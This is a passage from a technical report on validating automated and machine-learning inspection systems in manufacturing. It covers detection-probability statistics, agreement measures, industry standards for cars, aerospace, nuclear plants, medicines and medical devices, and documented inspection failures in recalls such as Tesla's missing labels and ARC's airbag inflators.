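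The calculation uses the Wald method, which assumes that the errors in the two fitted numbers follow a bell curve. Knott and Schubert Kabban (2022), in *Confidence Interval Comparisons For Probability of Detection On Hit/Miss Data*, warn that hit/miss studies are commonly too small for this assumption to hold. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, consider it usually adequate with 60 or more flaws, as long as the data are not sparse in the important size range.

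Unlike a zero-miss test, this kind of study only works if the system misses some flaws. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) cites advice that 30% to 50% of the flaws should be missed, and that about half of the flaws should fall in the size range where hits and misses overlap. Adding a hundred 5 mm cracks to the example would raise the share of cracks caught from 50% to 79% but would hardly change the a90/95, because the curve is already close to 100% at that size.

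Bismut and Straub (2021), in *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support*, trace the choice of 90% and 95% to an arbitrary decision about how cautious to be and to what was practical to test. An a90/95 does not measure how many cracks remain after inspection, which depends on how many cracks of each size the process makes.

An a90/95 is also meaningless without a false-reject rate, because a station that rejects every part catches cracks of every size. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) therefore limits comparisons to inspection methods with equal false-alarm rates.

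If the station produces a score, engineers can use it to test fewer flaws. Koshti and colleagues recommend at least ten flaws of one target size. They subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, about 2.36 for ten flaws, from the average score. If ten cracked parts average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the result is 0.56, and any threshold up to that value supports 90% detection at 95% confidence. A similar calculation on good parts gives the lowest threshold that keeps false rejects acceptable. The method is valid only if the scores, or a transformation of them such as the logarithm, follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with ten parts.

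### NASA's cracks from 1973

NASA still uses flaw sizes from a 1973 study for the Space Shuttle. Parker and colleagues re-examined the study and found several ways the test overstated how well the inspection worked.

Five to seven inspectors, depending on the method, had looked for 420 fatigue cracks in aluminium specimens. The study estimated the crack size at which each inspector met the 90/95 standard, then used these estimates to calculate a size at which 95% of inspectors should be able to meet it. To get enough cracks for the calculation, it grouped cracks of very different sizes. One group for eddy-current testing, which detects flaws by inducing electric currents in the metal, ranged from 0.4 to 4.5 mm deep. The study assigned each group's hit rate to the smallest crack in the group, so the large cracks, which are easier to find, raised that rate.

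When Parker and colleagues fitted modern curves to the same data, the crack depth that X-ray inspectors could reliably detect rose from 70% to 83% of the metal's thickness. The real detectable size may be even larger, because the makers had etched the specimens with chemicals after growing the cracks. Etching left many cracks visible to the naked eye on close inspection, and it is not required before an X-ray inspection. The study also had no specimens without cracks, so it could not measure false alarms. Parker and colleagues know of no failure caused by using these sizes.

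### Machined notches and natural cracks

Growing real cracks is slow and expensive, so many studies use notches cut by electrical discharge machining, in which sparks erode the metal. These notches have clean, straight sides. Thompson, Forsyth and Lindgren (2007) point out in *Discussion of Open Issues on Cracks Versus Notches* that a natural crack may contain oxide, its faces may touch, and it may follow a crooked path along the boundaries between metal grains.

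Piotrowski and Bode (2006), in *NDT Comparison of In-service Cracks, Manufactured Cracks and EDM Notches*, compared notches with natural cracks using eddy-current methods on aircraft joints that included parts of a retired Boeing 727. With one method, a 2.5 mm notch gave the same signal as a natural crack 2.8 mm long. With two others, the matching natural cracks were 5.7 and 6.1 mm long. A factory that tested either of those two methods only on notches could believe it would catch cracks less than half as long as those it really could catch. Signals from natural cracks also varied much more than those from notches, which would make the curve rise more slowly and the a90 larger. With a fourth method, the error went the other way, and the notch matched a natural crack only 2.0 mm long in a reassembled joint.

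The same problem probably affects cameras, though these figures don't apply to them. *Generation of POD curves in the absence of service-induced cracked components* gives the minimum width of a notch as about 0.3 mm. In the earlier example of a camera with 0.2 mm pixels, a crack 0.1 mm wide darkens a pixel by about half, but a notch 0.3 mm wide would make at least one pixel almost completely black.

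Koshti and colleagues require artificial flaws to give signals similar to or weaker than those of natural flaws. If notches give stronger signals, engineers have to measure the difference on some natural cracks and correct for it. A factory could do the same for a camera station by comparing its scores for a few natural defects with its scores for artificial defects of the same size.

Simulation can avoid the cost of making specimens. Xia and colleagues generated X-ray images of a weld with 105 simulated cracks, and five inspectors judged all the images twice, about a week apart. On average, the inspectors caught half the cracks that were 33 micrometres deep. The depth at which a crack became detectable varied with its width, its location and the thickness of the weld around it. The standard deviation of this depth was 15 micrometres between cracks, 4 between inspectors and 2 between an inspector's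 repeat judgements. Adding cracks therefore improves such a study much more than having the same ones inspected more times. The simulated cracks had simple, notch-like shapes, which Xia and colleagues warn do not represent natural damage.

### Curves for deep-learning detectors

Engineers can draw the same curves for neural networks, which lets them compare networks with human inspectors as well as with each other. In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) tested a crack detector on 239 photographs of bridges with each crack's length marked on the steel. The errors in the network's scores did not follow a bell curve, so the researchers could not use the method based on scores. Instead, they set a threshold and recorded hits and misses.

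A fit to the logarithm of crack length in millimetres gave *β*₀ = −1.890 and *β*₁ = 0.858, so a90 is exp((2.197 + 1.890) / 0.858), or 117 mm. Two published curves for human visual inspection of steel structures give 139 mm and 372 mm. The network did better than both for cracks shorter than about 150 mm. Above that length, its curve lies between the two human ones. At 300 mm, the network would miss about 5% of cracks, compared with 0.5% on the better human curve. However, the study behind that human curve included no cracks longer than 150 mm.

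The comparison probably favours the network. Human inspectors had already found and marked every crack in the 239 photographs, so the test included no cracks that people had missed, and the marks may have helped the network. Kompanets and colleagues set the threshold very low, at 0.01, where the network missed 10% of the cracks but produced false detections in 20% of the images. They did not compare the network with human inspectors at the same false-alarm rate.

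Their most useful result for a factory is the effect of image resolution. Adding pixels per millimetre to the model as a second variable significantly improved the fit. Their formula gives an a90 of about 1.4 m at 0.5 pixels per millimetre, 162 mm at 3 and 20 mm at 17. A curve that averages over all the photographs hides this difference, and a factory that changed its lens would need a new curve.

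*Quantifying the effect of X-ray scattering for data generation* (2023) notes a similar limitation in its curve for an X-ray network, which averages over different objects and over defect location and shape. Detection also has to be defined when a network outlines defects, and this paper counts a defect as found if an overlap measure, F1, exceeds 50%. A looser rule would have produced a smaller a90 from the same outlines.

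Curves can also show whether generated images are good enough for testing. *X-ray Image Generation as a Method of Performance Prediction for Real-Time Inspection* (2024) proposes drawing one curve from generated images and one from real images. If the curves are indistinguishable, the generator is accurate enough for predicting the network's performance. A factory still needs some real defects for this check, and the result doesn't apply to defect types it never photographed.

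### Agreement studies and Cohen's kappa

Many defects, such as a missing label or a wire in the wrong place, have no natural size. Factories often test pass/fail judgements on these with an attribute agreement study, in which several inspectors, or a station, judge the same parts more than once. The study compares each inspector's judgements with their own repeat judgements, with those of other inspectors, and with a reference, such as a microscope examination.

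Simple agreement has the same weakness as accuracy when most parts are good. If 20 of 200 parts are defective, a station that accepts everything agrees with the microscope on 90% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

*P*ₒ is the observed share of agreement. *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance if the two judges rejected parts at their usual rates but independently of each other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose a real station gives these results:

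| | Microscope: defective | Microscope: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station rejects | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Station accepts | 5 | 180 | 185 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The station and the microscope agree on 195 parts, so *P*ₒ is 0.975. The station rejects 7.5% of the parts and the microscope 10%, so by chance they would both reject 0.075 × 0.10 = 0.0075 of the parts and both accept 0.925 × 0.90 = 0.8325. The sum, *P*ₑ, is 0.84, so kappa is 0.135 / 0.16 = 0.84. On a widely used scale, any value above 0.8 counts as "almost perfect" agreement, but this station accepts a quarter of the defective parts.

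Kappa is high because it counts an escape and a false reject as equally bad. A station that caught all 20 defects but falsely rejected five good parts would have a kappa of 0.875, only slightly higher, even with no escapes. Kappa also depends on the share of defective parts in the test. If a station catches 75% of defective parts and never rejects a good one, its kappa is 0.84 when 10% of the parts are defective, but 0.75 when half are. For safety-critical parts, a factory therefore has to report the detection rate and the false-reject rate alongside kappa.

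High agreement between repeat runs is even weaker evidence. If the station in the table makes the same decisions on a second run, including accepting the same five defective parts, its kappa with itself is 1. Software usually gives the same answer to the same image, so repeating only the software step tests almost nothing. Removing and reloading each part, on different shifts and in different positions, is more informative, but a crack that the lighting never reveals will still be missed every time.

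Human inspectors can be consistently wrong too. The inspectors in Xia and colleagues' study varied little between their two sessions, so an inspector who missed a crack in the first session usually missed it again a week later. Two inspectors can also agree because they miss the same faint defects. Only comparing their results with a reference that is better than the inspection can reveal this.

### The Knapp comparison for injectable medicines

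Makers of injectable medicines inspect filled containers for particles such as glass, metal or fibres. Whether people see a particle depends on its size, colour and movement in the liquid, so they often disagree about the same container. The Knapp comparison therefore measures how often people reject each container and requires the machine to do at least as well.

A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how LEO Pharma applied the method at its factory in Vernouillet, France. The test kit contained 10% defective units, with particles of several materials and sizes, and 90% good ones. Five inspectors each inspected the whole kit ten times, which gave 50 verdicts per unit. Units they rejected at least 70% of the time formed the reject zone, units they rejected from 30% to just under 70% of the time formed the grey zone, and the rest formed the acceptance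 zone. The machine then inspects the kit repeatedly, and it passes if its average rejection rate for the reject-zone units is at least as high as the inspectors'.

An invented kit with five defective units shows how the scoring works.

| Particle | Rejected by people | Rejected by the machine | Counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large glass | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Steel | 90% | 100% | yes |
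| Rubber | 80% | 100% | yes |
| Dark fibre | 70% | 40% | yes |
| Pale fibre | 40% | 0% | no |
| Average of the four that count | 85% | 85% | |

The machine passes, although it is much worse than people at detecting fibres. Its better results on glass, steel and rubber make up for its worse results on dark fibre, and pale fibre isn't counted. To prevent this, a factory has to compare the detection rates for each type of particle separately.

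A machine also only has to match the inspectors, so if they catch 85% of the reject-zone units on average, one that misses 15% of them qualifies. The score doesn't include false rejects, so a machine that rejected every container would score 100%.

Harmless air bubbles complicated testing at LEO Pharma. If a bubble causes the machine to reject a unit that contains a particle, the test counts the particle as detected even though the machine missed it. The engineers therefore checked the saved images to see what had triggered each rejection. They had run each unit through the machine 50 times in front of several cameras, which left about 4,000 image sequences to review.

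To reduce this work, they used published tables to calculate the number of runs. For a human score and an expected machine score of 88%, the tables give a total of 914 inspections of reject-zone units. That takes 12 runs of a kit with 80 such units, or 31 runs of a kit with 30.

The two plans are equivalent under the formula, and roughly equivalent for deciding whether the machine matches people on that particular kit. But 80 particles inspected 12 times cover more shapes, colours and positions than 30 particles inspected 31 times. If particles vary as much as the cracks in Xia and colleagues' study, the larger kit is much better evidence of how the machine will perform on particles it has never inspected.

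## Standards and regulations for validating inspection

The tests a factory has to run depend on its industry. A car-parts supplier follows a quality standard because its customers insist on it, and a maker of injectable medicines has to follow manufacturing rules that government inspectors enforce. Many other documents are binding only when a contract or a regulator refers to them. Most of those that deal with machine learning require the model to stop learning before the test that approves it.

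### Cars

IATF 16949 is the quality-management standard of the International Automotive Task Force (IATF), a group of carmakers and trade associations. Clause 10.2.4, reproduced in the blog post *IATF16949:2016 {10.2.4} Error-proofing* (2024), covers error-proofing devices, which prevent or catch mistakes and can include camera stations. The factory must test each device with a real or simulated failure, keep records, and plan what to do when a device fails. It must also state the test frequency in its control plan, the document that lists every check on a process, and identify, control and verify any challenge parts it uses.

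The clause does not set a test frequency or a detection rate. A factory could meet it by sending one badly scratched part through the station each morning. That test would reveal a dead lamp, but not a drop in the share of faint pits the station catches.

The standard also requires a statistical study of each type of inspection system in the control plan. Many suppliers follow *Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA), Reference Manual Fourth Edition* (2010) from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a US trade body. The manual deals mainly with systems that can repeat a reading on the same part, so it suits gauges better than pass/fail cameras. VDA QMC (2026), the quality centre of the German car industry association VDA, listed a project in June to merge the manual with VDA's own Volume 5 and expected the project group to finish in the fourth quarter of 2027.

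A third document, the AIAG and VDA handbook on failure mode and effects analysis (2019), influences whether a factory buys a camera. Engineers using it list each way a process step can go wrong and rate its severity, frequency and chance of detection from 1 (best) to 10. The ratings favour technical controls over human vigilance (Quality Digest, 2020). Human inspection can receive a detection rating no better than 6, while a proven automatic station that stops or diverts the part can receive 4 or 3. For a rare fault that could injure someone, improving the detection rating from 6 to 4 lowers the priority for further action from medium to low.

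The rating depends more on the type of control than on its measured performance. Suppose a station catches 98% of defective parts, and re-inspectors then mistakenly clear 15% of those, the same rate at which See's inspectors passed defective parts. The two steps together catch 83%, slightly less than the 85% See's inspectors caught without a machine. Engineers who rate only the camera may overestimate how many defective parts the whole process catches.

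IATF 16949 dates from 2016 and has no rules specific to machine learning. Retraining a model falls under its general clauses on process changes, which require the factory to validate a change before introducing it. IATF (2026) plans a second edition for mid-2027, and Amtivo, a certification company, confirms that the 2016 edition stays valid until then. Software quality is one of the revision's five priorities, but the plan concerns embedded software. Another priority, launch management, includes how changes are handled, so it could affect retraining.

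VDA published *Artificial Intelligence in Quality Management* (2026) as a draft in March, and in June VDA QMC expected the final version in the fourth quarter. VDA's volumes are non-binding recommendations. ICNAP (2025), a Fraunhofer manufacturing research community, proposed a nine-phase approval process for AI-based quality control, from feasibility to continuous monitoring, because companies face unclear rules.

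### General machine vision

VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 is a series of guidelines from three German engineering associations for buyers and suppliers of vision systems in any industry. Part 2, VDI's *Machine vision* (2024), covers how to specify what the system must do. Part 3, VDI's *Machine vision/industrial image processing* (2017), covers the acceptance test. Buyer and supplier can compare the system's results with those of a reference inspection, or run a catalogue of sample parts through the system. Part 3's main example is the inspection of blister packs, first for one pocket and then for the whole pack. The distinction between pocket and pack matters because a false-reject rate of 0.1% per pocket becomes about 1% for a pack of ten.

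VDI's *Machine vision/industrial image processing*, Part 3.1 (2020), describes four ways to test an inspection system. Two use only the system's verdicts. In one, the system must judge a set of sample parts correctly, and in the other it must pass a statistical test with a sample size and error limit that the parties agree on beforehand. The other two examine how well the measurements behind the verdicts separate good parts from defective ones. These can reveal that a system caught every test defect but only by a narrow margin.

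The Part 3.1 methods apply only to static systems, and the guideline explicitly calls them unsuitable for systems that change their own classification during use. They can therefore be used to test a neural network whose weights and threshold stay fixed, but not a detector that keeps adapting, because the results would no longer describe the detector after its first update.

An acceptance test gives little information about later drift. For flat steel, the VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 series adds Part 4.1 (2020) on stability testing and Part 4.2 on classification. According to VDI (2024), the Part 4.2 methods also help users monitor performance during operation. *Efficient quality control through VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 guidelines* (Wiley Industry News, August 2025) reported that the associations were continuously adapting the series to progress in AI.

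### Aerospace and industrial X-rays

Aerospace guidance calls for more statistical evidence. MIL-HDBK-1823A, the US Department of Defense's 2009 guide to probability-of-detection curves, recommends at least 60 flawed sites for hit/miss data or 40 for scores, and at least three times as many flawless sites to measure false alarms. The handbook is guidance, so it binds a supplier only if a contract requires its use. Each curve describes one particular system, so a factory that retrained its network would need a new curve.

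NASA-STD-5009 covers the inspection of fracture-critical metal parts for spaceflight. Manufacturers that use one of five established methods, such as X-rays or dye penetrant, can assume fixed detectable flaw sizes, which go back to the 1973 study described earlier. To claim smaller sizes, they have to demonstrate 90% detection with 95% confidence. Camera inspection is not one of the five methods, so a camera station would need its own demonstration.

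According to Lindgren's *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory also holds that engineers who manage a structure's safety need AI to be validated with statistical bounds on its performance. The laboratory's projects combine machine learning with written rules and physical models, and they assist inspectors instead of replacing them.

ASTM's *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (2021) covers software that marks possible defects in digital X-ray images. The code and parameters must stay fixed after qualification, so deep learning is acceptable only if training ends first. The guide assumes that a person reviews the results, and states that software deciding alone may need further tests or controls. It therefore does not cover the usual factory station, which accepts most parts without human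 review.

### Nuclear power

The most detailed guidance on inspection with machine learning comes from the nuclear industry. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) wrote it for checks on power plant components, such as ultrasonic tests of welds, but considers its principles equally applicable to manufacturing. ENIQ sets out the general method in its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (fifth issue, April 2026).

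Proving performance statistically for every kind of defect would often require too many sample defects, so ENIQ combines two kinds of evidence. In practical trials, the system inspects test pieces with deliberate flaws, normally including those that experts consider hardest to find. In a technical justification, the applicant uses physics, modelling, laboratory work and experience to argue that the system would perform as well on flaws not in the test pieces. The applicant must also identify the essential parameters, the conditions that significantly affect the result, and keep them within stated limits for the qualification to be valid.

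An independent qualification body judges the evidence. In blind trials, where the inspectors do not know the locations of the flaws, the body hides identifying marks on the test pieces, locks away their drawings and supervises throughout. If it plans to reuse the pieces, it reveals nothing about the flaws even after the trial. A certificate for equipment and procedures can last indefinitely, but every technical change has to go back to the body, which decides whether to extend the certificate.

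ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) adapts this method to machine learning models. Applicants have to freeze the software, give its version number, describe the training data, and show that the data contains representative flaws and harmless features. The trial should be fully blind, and the worst-case flaws may include types that were scarce in the training data, to test whether the model has merely memorized its training examples.

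ENIQ concludes that a model needs qualification however the plant uses it. This applies to a model that works alone or chooses which areas a person will look at, and even to one that only double-checks a complete human analysis, because its results might influence the person.

The technical justification is supposed to cover defects absent from the trials. For ultrasound, an engineer can often calculate which crack will give the weakest echo. ENIQ expects the case for a machine-learning model to rest more on experiments than on physical reasoning, so a neural network's justification gives less help with untested defects, even though they are where it is needed most.

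ENIQ also recommends monitoring the false-call rate as an early warning. An inspection has far more opportunities for false calls than for misses, so unfamiliar data will probably affect the false-call rate first. In the earlier examples, monitoring it would have revealed the new lamp but not the worn mould, which barely changed the total number of rejects.

Qualification bodies seem to think ENIQ's framework can work for inspection systems with a machine-learning component. *Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* reports that the people consulted considered the framework flexible enough for such systems.

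### Medicines

Annex 1 of the EU's Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) guidelines sets the rules for making sterile medicines. The version that took effect in August 2023 requires manufacturers to inspect every filled container of an injectable product individually. If they use an automatic machine, they must validate it on known defects and show that it performs at least as well as manual inspection. They must also test it with representative defects before start-up and at regular intervals during each batch, and track trends in each type of defect. This testing schedule makes Annex 1 stricter than the car industry's clause, which lets the factory set the interval.

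In the United States, chapter 790 of the *United States Pharmacopeia* (USP) requires manufacturers to inspect every container for visible particles and then check a sample of those that passed. For a batch of 20,000, the standard sampling plan is to check 315 containers and accept the batch if no more than five contain particles. A batch with particles in 1% of its containers would pass about 90% of the time, so this check catches only gross failures. Chapter 1790 gives non-mandatory advice on inspection methods, test kits and training.

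In 2025, the European Commission consulted on a new Annex 22 for AI. The draft, also available as *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, covers models in critical uses, including those that accept or reject products. It allows only models that are static, meaning they do not learn during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses. A conventional defect classifier with fixed weights would qualify. Even with a deterministic model, repeated inspections of the same product can give different results because the camera takes a slightly different picture each time.

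Before testing, the maker has to describe the images the model will receive, including rare variations, and divide them into subgroups such as types and severities of defect. The test set has to be large enough for adequate statistical confidence in every subgroup. This prevents good results on scratches from hiding bad ones on pits, but as the previous section showed, proving 99% detection separately for ten defect types takes 2,990 defective parts.

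Several other provisions deal with problems described earlier:

- The model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the maker has to measure that process first.
- Staff who train the model should not have had access to the test data, or should work in a pair with someone who has not.
- Physical objects from the final test should not have appeared in training, unless their features are independent.
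- The draft discourages test data that generative AI has produced, which restricts the use of synthetic defects.
- The maker should review which features led to each decision, for example with heatmaps.
- If confidence is very low, the maker should consider letting the model answer "undecided".

The last provision would help only if the model's confidence were lower when it was wrong. The bottle classifier that Abbassi and colleagues tested was nearly as confident in its wrong classifications as in its correct ones.

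After release, the maker has to monitor the model's performance and check whether new images still resemble the ones it was approved for. The draft's example of a problem to watch for is a deteriorating lamp. Whenever the model, the system or the process changes, the maker must decide whether to test again and document that decision. This includes changes to the objects the camera photographs, so a shinier glass vial from a new supplier could trigger a retest even if the software is unchanged.

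Annex 22 was still a draft in late 2026. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that regulators had finished reviewing the comments by April, and that many respondents opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies and preferred rules based on the risk of each use. The European Medicines Agency scheduled a workshop on the question for 30 June and 1 July. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the agency was reassessing the exclusion of adaptive and probabilistic models. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a vendor's guide updated on 19 October, still treats the 2025 text as a consultation draft.

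### Medical devices

US medical device makers have to validate the software they use in production. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). The agency issued the final guidance in September 2025. NSF's *FDA Final Guidance Computer Software Assurance (CSA)* (2026) records that the agency updated it on 3 February 2026.

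Under the guidance, a maker should define what the software does, judge what could happen if it failed, and scale the testing to that risk. Software that decides whether a product is acceptable with little or no human review counts as a high process risk. A station that accepts pacemaker parts on its own would need rigorous testing, while a program that only draws charts of reject rates would need much less. The guidance sets no detection rate or number of test parts, so the maker has to set them.

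*FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* (Craven, 2025) reports that the FDA added examples and clearer definitions but did not resolve some concerns about validating certain kinds of software. A manufacturer that retrains a model therefore has to decide for itself how much of the original validation to repeat.

### The EU AI Act and Machinery Regulation

Two EU laws that apply across industries affect inspection software less than their names suggest. The AI Act places its heaviest duties, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. A system tied to a product is normally high-risk if it is either the product itself or a safety component of it, and if EU law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

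Inspection software usually stays in the factory and is not a component of the product it inspects. On this reading, most factory inspection falls outside the high-risk group, even when the parts are safety-critical. Zanon Diaz and colleagues are more cautious about the highest-risk medical devices and examine how their makers could meet the high-risk duties, so the question isn't settled for those makers. The same software could also become high-risk if, for instance, a factory used inspection results to evaluate individual workers, because the Act's provisions on employment could then apply.

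The Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It protects people near machines, so it applies to an inspection station's robot arm and conveyor like those of any other machine. It sets special requirements for machine-learning components that carry out a safety function, such as a camera that stops a robot when someone steps too close. Checking a casting for cracks is not a safety function of the machine, but a factory that used one camera system for both jobs would have to meet these requirements.

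### How the rules compare

The table compares the rules for five industries. The row for medicines refers to the Annex 22 draft.

| Industry | Defects absent from the tests | Drift | Retraining | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Factory chooses its own challenge parts | Repeat tests, at an interval the factory sets | General rules on process changes | Plan for reacting to a failed test |
| General machine vision | Result applies to the sample parts | Methods assume a constant system | New acceptance test | – |
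| Nuclear | Technical justification and blind trials | Watch false calls and field experience | Qualification body reviews the change | Qualify the model even if a person also checks |
| Medicines | Test rare variations; consider "undecided" | Monitor performance and images | Retest, or justify not doing so | More human review if the maker tests the model less |
| Medical devices | Maker scales tests to the risk | Calibrate or verify measuring equipment at set intervals or before use | Validate again | Less human review means higher risk |

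None of these rules requires a factory to show that its inspection station catches unanticipated types of defect. A regulator could hardly set a numerical requirement for this, since a test needs examples. It could, however, require evidence from defect types deliberately left out of training, as in Valeo's test set of piezo elements. ENIQ's advice to include flaw types that were scarce in the training data comes closest to this.

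The nuclear guidance and the medicines draft address drift most explicitly, and Annex 1 already requires regular tests with challenge parts. Monitoring and challenge parts reveal different problems, so a factory making safety-critical parts has reason to use both, whatever its industry's rules require.

Human review is the weakest common safeguard. The medicines draft allows a maker to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision and the maker monitors that person's performance. In the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, however, workers passed some of the defective boards that the AI had correctly flagged. Reviewers also cannot catch defects the machine misses unless they review every part, which on a line that makes a million parts would bring back the manual inspection that the camera replaced.

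### Frozen models and controlled updates

The main argument for freezing a model is that a test result applies only to the version tested. If the model keeps updating, its approved detection rate may no longer be accurate a week later. A frozen model also cannot learn to accept a defect, and it makes escaped defects easier to investigate because engineers can run the stored image through the same version to find out why the part passed.

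Factory conditions can still change after the software is frozen. If the lighting or camera position changes and the factory is not allowed to update its model, the system can reject many good parts, and staff may respond by raising the rejection threshold. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), written for shipping, calls for continuous monitoring and dynamic adjustments.

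Most of the rules that exclude learning systems forbid changes during use but do not forbid new versions. In one arrangement that ENIQ describes, the qualified model, M1, stays frozen and makes the decisions, while a copy, M2, keeps learning from new inspection data. Nobody may use M2's results until it has passed qualification as the next version. ENIQ's detailed guidance does not cover such schemes. Re-inspection labels only the parts that M1 has flagged, so the factory would also need to add labelled samples of accepted parts.

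A regulator could also approve certain updates in advance. The FDA does this for AI in medical devices, based on a plan in which the maker describes the intended changes, how it will test them and what they could affect. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems that continue to learn do not need a new assessment for changes the provider defined at the first one. Neither provision covers ordinary production inspection. A similar plan for a factory might allow engineers to refresh PatchCore's memory after a lamp change, provided the detector then passed a fixed test, but not to add a new defect type or raise the threshold.

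Frequent model updates can require more defective test parts than a factory has. A factory that updated its model every month and tested each version for 99% detection on 299 fresh defective parts would need 3,588 a year, about ten times as many as the line in the earlier examples produces. It would have to reuse parts, and developers who learn which ones a model missed can tune the next version to catch them. ENIQ's practice of keeping blind test pieces secret would reduce this risk if someone other than the developers ran the test and reported only whether the model passed. Even then, repeated attempts give a poor model more chances to pass by luck, so the plan also has to limit how many versions the factory may submit.

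## Documented failures and deployments in industry

For each failure below, official documents, or published accounts of them, show that a check was in place and that the product, or the batch it came from, still got through. A recall alone does not show this, because the factory may never have checked for the defect. Only one case definitely involved a camera. The others involved position sensors, test firings, battery diagnostics or visual checks of medicines, but cameras can fail for many of the same reasons.

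The cases in this section cannot show how often inspection fails. Public records over-represent failures that reached a regulator. A car maker files a recall report once it has determined that a product has a safety defect or breaks a standard, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA's) *2025 Annual Recalls Report* (2026). The public may never learn of a missed defect that a later check catches or that never causes trouble. NHTSA's recall form has fields for the cause and the production dates but not for the inspection that should have caught the defect, so it is hard to search the more than 4,500 vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025 for failed inspections.

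### Missing labels on the Tesla Model Y

Cars sold in the United States must carry a certification label, which includes weight limits. Tesla uses an automated vision-scanning tool to check that each car has one. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V315* (2026) describes how this check failed on the Model Y. On 17 April 2026, Tesla found a car without a label during a routine internal audit at its factory in Fremont, California. It then discovered that the tool was "performing inconsistently". In May it recalled 14,575 cars and estimated that 45% of them lacked the label.

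Tesla made the affected cars between 17 November 2024 and 21 April 2026, so the first ones left the line 17 months before the audit. Tesla's owner page, *Missing Model Y Certification Label Recall*, confirms the 2024 date. Electrek's *Tesla recalls 14,575 Model Ys because they may be missing a sticker* instead dates the fault from November 2025, and Quartz (2026) reports that it lasted nearly six months.

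Tesla left the cause field blank. The Fremont team fixed its tool on the day of the audit. The Austin, Texas, factory added manual checks on 21 April and fixed its tool on 7 May. Because the fault occurred at both plants, its cause may be something they share, such as software or settings, but Tesla has not confirmed this.

Customers were unlikely to reveal the problem, since few people look for this label, and Tesla had received no warranty claims or field reports about it. The remaining way to find it was to audit cars. On average, about 13 cars a day left the plants without a label. If the two plants together built 1,000 Model Ys a day and the labels went missing at a steady rate, auditing one random car a day would have had a 99% chance of finding a missing label within a year. Either the audits were less frequent than that, or they did not usually cover the label, or most of the labels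 went missing in the last few months.

### Seat recliners with a missing segment

A recliner is the mechanism that holds a seat's backrest at the chosen angle. The seat supplier Adient made one with four internal toothed segments, but some left the factory with only three. Adient's *Lever 3000 (Load class 2000 Nm) Missing Teeth Segment*, a set of slides on NHTSA's website, traces the fault to a badly adjusted gripper that sometimes placed a segment in its slot at a tilt. When the carriers moving the parts along the line collided, a tilted segment could fall out before the next assembly step.

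Adient checked every recliner for this segment with a position sensor, not a camera. The sensor's pins sat 6 mm from the segment's centre, where a tilted segment was almost the same height as a flat one, so the sensor accepted the tilted segment, which later fell out. Adient's engineers had not considered tilted segments in their analysis of how the process could fail. In January 2019 they enlarged the pins and moved them to the middle, and in February they corrected the grippers. The slides do not give the date when anyone first found a missing segment.

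Adient could then search for defective recliners among those it had already made, because the line had recorded how far an internal part of each one turned before meeting resistance. When a segment is missing, the part turns about 4.86 degrees further. The angle also drifts between production batches, so Adient compared each recliner's angle with the median of the next 100 and flagged the recliner if its angle was more than 2.43 degrees higher.

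The standard deviation of the angle was at most 0.54 degrees, which puts the limit 4.5 standard deviations above the angle of a typical good recliner and as far below that of a typical defective one. If the angles follow a normal distribution, about three in a million recliners of either kind would be misclassified. Adient opened all the flagged recliners and found a segment missing in each. Its method would have failed if most of the recliners in a run of 100 had lacked a segment, because the median would have risen too.

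### Welds in airbag inflators

An airbag inflator is a metal canister that releases gas in a crash. ARC Automotive, and Delphi under licence from ARC, made about 51 million inflators with friction welds, which join two pieces by spinning one against the other. This process can leave loose metal, called weld flash, that blocks the only opening for the gas. The pressure then bursts the canister and throws fragments at the driver or passenger. Some welds were also too weak to hold. NHTSA set out this evidence in the Federal Register (2024). By then, seven of the inflators had ruptured in vehicles in the United States, killing one person and injuring at least seven. At least four more had ruptured abroad, including one that killed a driver in Canada.

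ARC's main check was a lot acceptance test, in which it fired randomly chosen inflators from each shift's production on each line. If one ruptured, ARC quarantined the whole lot. Firing an inflator destroys it, so the company could test only a few. If one inflator in a lot of 2,000 were blocked and ARC fired six, the chance of picking the blocked one would be 0.3%. NHTSA found that inflators from some lots that had passed the test later ruptured in cars.

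*No Recall of 50 Million ARC Airbag Inflators, For Now* lists an inflator rupture in a 2002 Chrysler minivan in January 2009, but NHTSA did not open its investigation until July 2015. ARC reported 34 ruptures in lot tests after NHTSA ordered it to disclose them, and NHTSA linked 23 of these to the same causes as the ruptures on the road. Manufacturers had treated each rupture as a problem with one lot, although the causes were present in several plants over many years.

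An ARC airbag inflator ruptured in a lot test, but ARC failed to quarantine the whole lot. It had already shipped, or went on to ship, some of the inflators, and BMW had to recall 36 cars. A factory with camera inspection runs the same risk if rejected parts can get back onto the line.

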